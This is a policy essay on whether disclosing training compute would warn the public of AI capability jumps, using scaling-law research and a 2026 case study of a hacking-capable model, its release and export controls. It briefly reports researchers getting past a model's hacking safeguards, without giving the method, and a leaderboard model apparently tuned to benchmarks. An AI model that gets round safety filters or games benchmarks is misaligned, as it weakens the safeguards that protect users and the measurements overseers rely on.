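ChatGPT is a weak test of whether disclosing compute would help, because very little of the surprise it caused came from undisclosed compute. The harder case is a model that really is much better than the trend predicted. If companies had to publish the size of each training run when it started, outsiders would know about a very large one months before they could test the finished model. Whether that would warn them of a capability jump depends on how closely a model's abilities follow its training compute.

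### Scaling laws

Training compute is a very good guide to how accurately a model predicts text. Researchers measure this with the loss, a number for the model's average error on the next token. Lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly along this curve:

L(C) = E + k · C⁻ᵅ

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C operations. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant k sets the size of the avoidable loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Researchers estimate E, k and α from models they have already trained, then extend the curve to larger ones.

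Suppose E is 1.70, α is 0.05, and a model's avoidable error is 0.50, so its loss is 2.20. Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which brings the loss down to 2.15. A hundred times the compute brings it to 2.10.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that real loss curves show only tiny deviations from the predicted trend over several orders of magnitude. They argue that this makes large models a safer investment, because a company can calculate a model's loss before it pays for the training run. OpenAI published a curve of this kind for GPT-4 but hid the compute scale.

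But a loss of 2.10 doesn't tell a teacher or a security engineer anything. They need to know what the model can do.

### Why smooth error can produce sudden skills

Ganguli and colleagues also found that particular skills can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model was right 80% of the time. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

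They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change a lot while average performance barely changes.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* popularised the term "emergent" for skills that smaller models lack and larger ones have. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these skills might only seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case of all-or-nothing scoring, in which an underlying score rises gradually with scale but the test reports only whether it has passed a threshold, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1.

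Hacking shows why this matters for warnings. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the model must get every step right, and its chance of success is the same at each one:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of an attack while someone who tracks only completed attacks sees almost nothing and then a serious threat. Completed attacks are still what matter to the victim, so Schaeffer's argument doesn't make the jump harmless. But it does suggest that a developer could often predict a jump by measuring the right thing on smaller models, which an outsider who knows only the compute can't do.

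Other researchers think some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that certain skills appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under smoother scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic on which it reports discontinuities even after the metric is changed. It also questions how Schaeffer's group decided what counts as a jump. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fall below the group's cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

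If skills do improve sharply once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, compute could help predict those jumps, because compute predicts loss. But researchers would have to know the threshold for each skill, and they usually learn it from a model that has already passed it.

Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody has tried the right input, and a scaling curve can't predict a skill that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

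### What Prescriptive Scaling found

Researchers have kept trying to predict test scores directly from compute, with mixed results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy "scales predictably with training compute". A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) said that reliable prediction "remains a challenge". Both can be right, because predictions tend to work when one team trains a family of models in the same way and get worse when the models come from different companies with different methods. Outsiders trying to anticipate the next frontier model are in the second situation.

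*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale study of how high a score developers can reach after post-training, given the compute used in pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and in post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason or specialise.

They used about 5,000 existing test results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They also tested about 2,400 more models themselves, from releases between April 2024 and March 2026. For each test they fitted an S-shaped curve:

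q(z) = y₀ + H · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, so each extra unit of z means ten times as much compute. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is y₀, H is the most that compute can add to it, and a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply.

Zhang and colleagues placed the curve so that about 98% of the models with a given amount of compute score below it. They didn't use the single best score because of outliers such as one small model whose name includes "Benchmaxx". It scored 83% on a reasoning test called BBH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. They didn't investigate why, but the name suggests that the model was tuned to score well on benchmarks.

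| Test | Subject | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold in the next period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Mostly, with some early drift |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, scores kept rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Yes |
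| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

To see whether the curve held over time, they sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

That result is good but less impressive than it sounds. An error of 2 points can mean that 4% of new models beat the curve instead of 2%, and a warning depends on the best models. Averaged over all six tests, the curve was off by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6. On another measure, which also counts how far the models land from the line, the curve was about a fifth better than the flat line. Compute clearly helps with prediction, but a lot of the apparent accuracy is due to the question being easy.

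The checks also stayed within ranges of compute that earlier models had covered. A government worried about the next frontier model needs a prediction for a run larger than any before it, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. Each check covered only the next period, about three months. Their own tests of models extend the evidence to March 2026, and the old curves still mostly held as upper limits, with exceptions in mathematics.

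The size of a training run is a poor guide to mathematical ability. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, with no change in size. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. When they looked at frontier models, including closed ones, scores on a version of GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. The companies' unreleased models also had their best-known successes of 2026 in mathematics.

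Zhang and colleagues expect that a new kind of training method would show up as a group of models above the curve, which would be a reason to refit the curve, but the models would already exist by then.

### How much of the frontier is compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence for disclosure. It analysed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the differences in MMLU-Pro performance at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation.

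The frontier figure is so high because compute for the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed every other factor. Next year's largest run is more likely to be 5 or 10 times the size of this year's. In their estimates, ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 69%.

They also compared models from the same developer after allowing for compute and release period. The model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. By the same formula, two such models with equal compute and scores centred on 50% would score about 35% and 65%. That gap is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. An outsider who knew the exact size of a run would still face this much uncertainty about the score. For MATH Level 5, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

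### Reasoning, distillation and better data

The amount of compute used to train a model can be a misleading guide to its capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

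The reason was a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found better ways to train "reasoning" models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the approaches that succeed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this let a company reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies by benchmark. In its example, a company spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training to match a model that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

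Disclosing GPT-5's training compute would have ended the talk of a hundredfold scale-up, but anyone who used the figure to predict the model's ability would have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

The scaling law held. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow used the eight text models in Meta's Llama 3 family to estimate how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, and found that GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded that estimate. Bigger pre-training runs still helped, but companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

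The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that, with experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A disclosure rule would have to specify whether it covers compute for the final run or for all of development.

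Distillation makes the definition harder still. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, then 10²⁵ FLOP to train a small one on the large model's outputs. It could report 10²⁵ FLOP for the small model or, including the large one, 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is 11 times as much. Epoch AI raises the same problem with synthetic data (training text that another model wrote) and doesn't settle which total is right.

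Better data and methods also let developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that advances shared across the field made compute about 7.5 times as effective between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the later period could therefore match one of 10²⁵ in the earlier period and still fall far below the EU's threshold. Longer reasoning at run time also improves capabilities without changing training compute, which is why Ord wanted companies to disclose capabilities.

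### Estimating a run that a company hides

Outsiders already make their own estimates of undisclosed runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes the three main methods.

The best way to estimate the size of a training run is to count its operations, as with GPT-3, but outsiders usually lack both the parameter count and the token count for a closed model.

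The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the share of the top speed that they achieved in practice. That share, the utilisation, is typically 30–50% in a large run, because chips spend time waiting for data. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI started from a published figure of about 2,500 chip-days and calculated:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

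The remaining method estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Analysts fit a curve to models whose compute they know, then use it to estimate how much compute a new model would have needed to reach its scores. Epoch AI tested this by hiding the true figure for one model or family at a time. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

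Epoch AI doesn't use the benchmark method for reasoning models, which now include most leading models. The method also can't provide early warning, because it requires the scores that a warning is supposed to predict.

Epoch AI grades compute estimates across its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The true value is meant to fall within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 of a likely one, and within a factor of 31 of a speculative one. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the range runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to about 2,000 times.

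### The public estimate for 2026 models

The same method gives the figure that outsiders often use for the largest models of 2026. It assumes that a company used 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, for three months:

200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links this amount to "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed it, and every input except the length of a second is an assumption. The speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the older 16-bit kind and about twice as fast. Changing the inputs within plausible limits gives:

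| Chips | Arithmetic | Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 30% | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 200,000 | 8-bit | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 400,000 | 8-bit | 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest. Even the lowest is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶, so the range doesn't matter for judging whether a run crossed them. But it is far too wide to show whether a run was unusually large. Epoch AI guessed that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2026 run in the table could be from 1.2 to 63 times as large as that. Compute for the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, so outsiders can't tell whether such a run was ahead of the trend or behind it.

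Expert forecasts of the timing haven't been much better. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from late 2025, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that there would be no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had started the year with about 500,000. Using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he said, because the company also needed them for customers and experiments. If the public estimate for Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic completed such a run by mid-2026.

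### What data centres and spending reveal

Large data centres are hard to hide, and companies often boast about them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of individual sites. OpenAI has disclosed the most, reporting about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the last figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. It estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million on the same date, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 1.7 million.

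These totals let outsiders estimate an upper limit on the size of a training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training. A three-month run using that entire half at its year-end size, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, would have reached about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A much larger run would have required taking chips away from customers. Companies also announce capacity well before they switch it on, so outsiders can often tell a year or more ahead that the limit will rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

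Real training runs are probably well below the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Outsiders can count buildings and estimate their power supply, but they can't see whether the chips inside are training one huge model, testing hundreds of small ones or running models for customers. The split is even less clear at Google and Meta, which also use their chips for advertising and recommendations. Google also rents chips out. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

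A company can also buy or rent existing chips faster than it can build a data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site built by its rival xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That is more than the number assumed in the public estimate for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anyone trying to predict Anthropic's next model from the company's own construction sites would have missed this capacity.

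Spending reports help check the totals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But the $10 billion figure combines training, experiments and serving customers, and the public sees it only after the quarter ends.

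### Disclosing compute, test scores or both

One clear advantage of compute is that a company can disclose it early. Suppose a three-month training run starts on 1 January and the company uses the model privately for another three months before releasing it on 1 July. Publishing the planned compute on the first day would give outsiders six months to prepare for a large model, while publishing test scores when training ends would give them three months to prepare for particular abilities.

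The longer notice is vague. It would give a government testing body a reason to reserve staff, and it would narrow the very wide range of public estimates. But a software company still couldn't tell whether the model would be much better at hacking, or a school which homework the model could do. A small figure for the run's size could also be falsely reassuring, as GPT-5's would have been.

If a company will disclose only test scores or the size of a training run, the test scores are more useful. They reflect every source of improvement, including better data, reinforcement learning and distillation, provided that testers let the model reason for as long as real users would. Scores have to cover individual steps as well as complete tasks, or a model that is close to a dangerous ability will look harmless. They also cover only the skills that someone chose to test, and the company may make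 that choice.

Publishing both the size of a training run and the model's scores would help outsiders judge what might happen after a jump. If a model is far above the trend because its training run was ten times larger, rivals will need a similar number of chips to match it. If the run was an ordinary size, the company has probably found a better method, and others could catch up with much smaller runs once they work it out or copy it. The second case leaves defenders less time before the ability spreads, and outsiders can't recognise it from scores alone.

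Developers could also publish forecasts. They know their own methods and can test smaller models trained the same way, and predictions from compute work best under those conditions. A company that published the model's expected hacking and coding scores at the start of a run, then corrected them during training, could give early, specific warning. Its forecasts would sometimes be wrong, and rivals would read them too.

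## What early notice of Claude Mythos did in 2026

A developer can also warn people after training, by announcing what a model can do before selling it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. The company had kept the model secret for weeks, warned some officials privately and leaked the news by accident before it warned everyone, so the case doesn't test any one policy on its own.

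| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on a leaked draft announcement | 30 |
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is privately warning officials | 33 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model; US officials meet bank chiefs | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 105 |
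| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws the model | 108 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 127 |

### The hidden period and the notice that followed

There were signs during training that Mythos would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its own systems. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos could discover and exploit "zero-day" flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Largely because of this, Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale.

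The hidden period lasted 42 days if it ended with Anthropic's announcement, or 30 if it ended with the leak. Both are short compared with GPT-4's roughly seven months. The public then had 63 days' notice before Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. If Anthropic had announced Mythos on the first day and released Fable on the same date, the public would have had 105 days' notice. Secrecy therefore removed 40% of the possible notice, although an announcement in February would probably have been vague because the company was still finding out what the model could do.

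### The leak

The first public warning about Claude Mythos was accidental. The software behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished items were publicly accessible. One was a draft blog post that described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model and blamed human error.

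The leak brought the public warning forward by 12 days. Anthropic already planned to announce the model and give defenders a head start, so the leak mainly changed the timing. The public first got the company's own description of the model, and the test results came later with the formal announcement. Nothing Nolan reported from the draft would have helped a criminal break into a computer.

Specialists already had other clues. In February, OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high capability" in cybersecurity. The same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software already in use. Anthropic had also disclosed in late 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. As with ChatGPT, someone who followed the field closely could have seen where it was heading,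 but not how far the next model would go.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* then reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Anthropic has confirmed that it talked to US officials before the announcement but has not confirmed when the talks began, so outsiders can't tell how much private notice the government had.

### Whether the February risk report should have covered Mythos

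Anthropic's own rules might have required it to disclose the model sooner. On the day staff began using Mythos, the company put into effect a new version of its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy introduced regular Risk Reports, which must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determines "could pose significant risks" beyond those of its public ones.

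Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of these, left Mythos out. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* notes that the report's claims apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

The omission probably didn't break the policy. Anthropic has to cover an internal model only once it determines that the model poses significant extra risk, and on 24 February it had only just finished a short review with a reassuring result. But the policy doesn't specify when the company has to make that determination, so a developer could comply and still use a powerful model for months before deciding whether it poses that risk.

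The policy also set two deadlines for publishing a discussion of a new model's risks between regular reports. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on a forum about AI safety, examined both:

- For an internal model, the discussion is due within 30 days of the determination. If Anthropic had made the determination on the first day, the deadline would have been about 26 March, which happens to be the day of the leak. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, which was on time only if it decided around 8 March or later, or never decided that the model counted.
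- For a publicly deployed model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the discussion is due at deployment. Several large companies had been using Mythos for weeks before 7 April.

The post's author thought Anthropic had probably missed the second deadline and found the first unclear. One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means the public can use the model, which wasn't the case. Another pointed out that Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment in its system card when explaining why it was discussing the risks. The policy doesn't define the term, so neither side can settle the matter from the text.

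Anthropic also changed the wording on 2 April. The old version compared an internal model's risks with those of public models, and the new one compares them with those of models in an earlier Risk Report. Anthropic listed two minor clarifications that day and said its other edits were for style and clarity. The forum post's author observed that the change came too late to excuse a missed deadline in March.

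The policy's scope matters more for warning time than the dispute does. Its rule on internal models covers four dangers: two kinds of help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. It doesn't cover hacking, so even on the strictest reading, Anthropic didn't have to tell the public about the ability that made Mythos famous. The company also said that its decision to limit the release didn't come from the policy.

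On 14 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revealed in a later, 186-page Risk Report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest at the time of the June release.

### How large the jump was

The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

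| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Someone who had planned around the trend would have expected a model this good at hacking in about November. If Anthropic had announced it on 24 February, that person would have heard 42 days sooner, recovering about 1.4 of the seven lost months. On the central estimate, secrecy therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the lost time, and the rest came from how good the model was. Secrecy's share would be nearly half if the model was only three months ahead of the trend, and about a tenth if it was 13 months ahead.

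The first comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 confused people because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before it was finished) was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the version partners received in April was much better. People who tested the early version and saw little difference from GPT-5.5 may have been right. Some tests were also too easy to separate the models, since both scored near the maximum.

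This makes it harder to say when the hidden period began. If the version staff used on 24 February was more like the early checkpoint, Anthropic didn't yet have the full ability it announced in April, and the hidden period for that ability was shorter than 42 days.

Much of the gap appeared on harder tests of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and awards up to 16 points for each, with full marks for an attack that can run any code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from real software. Epoch AI adjusted the ExploitGym scores because the test's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a complete attack, but it found that the exact figure had little effect on its results.

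The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, also found a clear advance. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The averages suggest steady progress, which can still produce a sudden first success because the attack fails if any step does.

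AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. But the model got further with more computing power and was still improving at the limit AISI set, so the results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Project Glasswing and the rise in recorded flaws

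Anthropic announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations the model for defensive work. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

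The early notice of Claude Mythos combined private access with a public warning. Some partners had the model for a few weeks before 7 April, while it was still supposed to be secret from everyone else. After that date, everyone knew roughly what Mythos could do, but only the partners could use it to look for flaws in their own software.

The partners and other large organisations soon reported many more flaws. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws that 21 notable organisations entered in a standard public register. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Later entries will probably raise these figures, because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

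But the rise doesn't show how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because the organisations were also spending much more on the search:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

If the 21 organisations spent 3.6 times as much in May as in an average month of 2025, the whole rise could have happened with no improvement in the models. Outsiders don't know how much they spent. The credits for Glasswing alone could explain a large increase, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme called Daybreak. Epoch AI also had no good benchmark for finding flaws in source code, though it had several for exploiting them.

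Other evidence is mixed. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already run several AI tools on it. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

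Firefox is the strongest example on the other side. Wiblin reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the browser had 25 security fixes in January, about 65 a month in February and March, and 423 in April. The search used Opus 4.6 and new software for directing it in February and March, and Mythos in April. The first increase therefore came without Mythos, but the second was much larger. Greater spending could explain part of the second increase. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos to be as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos didn't find any new kinds of flaw.

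Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos's main advantage was probably in checking and ranking them. A model that can build a working attack can show that a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of time. A team that can investigate 100 reports a week confirms 20 real flaws if a fifth of the reports are correct and 80 if four-fifths are, even if the model is no better at finding flaws.

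Glasswing therefore gave large software makers a useful head start, although nobody knows how much of the benefit came from Mythos rather than from money and attention. The companies might have found many of the same flaws in February if someone had paid for a thorough search with Opus 4.6. Some recorded flaws may not have been repaired, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

### How investors and banks reacted

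Mythos is a fairer test than GPT-2 of whether news of a dangerous ability causes panic, because independent testers confirmed that the ability was real. The first visible reaction was in the stock market. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reported that news of the leak lowered the share prices of cybersecurity companies. ARY News' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* reported that shares of Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike fell sharply. Both companies joined Glasswing as launch partners less than two weeks later.

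The fall may have been an overreaction to a draft blog post, or a reasonable bet that cheap AI tools would replace some of what these companies sell. Either way, it cost investors money but didn't hinder anyone's defences. Complete silence would have delayed the market's response until Anthropic announced the model, but investors could then have judged it by the test results and the list of partners.

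The banks' regulators reacted on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks at short notice, including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Canada's central bank met the country's lenders three days later, and the Bank of England reportedly planned a similar meeting.

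The meeting was a proportionate response, though it sounded dramatic. Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, and asking banks to check their defences is a small burden compared with the damage from a successful attack. Anthropic was fighting the government in court at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, so private notice evidently didn't depend on good relations between the two.

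The banks got uneven notice. JPMorgan was a launch partner, but the five banks above were not. Unless they were among the 40 or so additional organisations, their first official warning came the same day as everyone else's, 12 days after the leak.

It is also not entirely clear who decided to hold Mythos back. Anthropic presented the limited release as its own decision, based on its tests, but Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that the company had agreed to wait until officials had "figured everything out". Both accounts could be true if Anthropic decided first and then promised the government that it would stick to that decision.

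### The June export controls

The most drastic reaction came more than two months after the public learned about Mythos. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only a small group of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. The underlying model was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that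 night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A US official later confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way past Fable's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

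If that account is right, the order was an overreaction, because attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, agreed. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the response was "way out of line" with the research and that the questions were ones a normal defender would ask. But Anthropic, which had shown her the report, had an obvious interest in the outcome. Officials may also have had reasons they left out of the letter.

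The terms of Fable's return also suggest that the original problem was small. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it.

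The government acted abruptly even though it had known about Mythos since at least April and had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Critics of secrecy argue that people react in haste when they learn of an ability too late, but here officials had early notice. They lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a newly discovered bypass was. Their voluntary framework for frontier models was ten days into its 60-day drafting period and, in any case, concerned access before release.

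Anthropic and several partners afterwards began drafting a scale for rating bypasses. Their proposal scores each bypass on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first of these. Nothing in the scale depends on details of Fable, so companies and officials could have written the scale in April or May.

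### Whether the warning was exaggerated

Sceptics argued that Anthropic had overstated the danger. Epoch AI reports that they pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos on many hacking benchmarks and which OpenAI had released without causing a disaster. The benchmark results were similar partly because some tests used the early checkpoint and some were too easy. The lack of a disaster is better evidence that the danger was overstated, but GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked, and attackers may have needed more time to learn how to use it.

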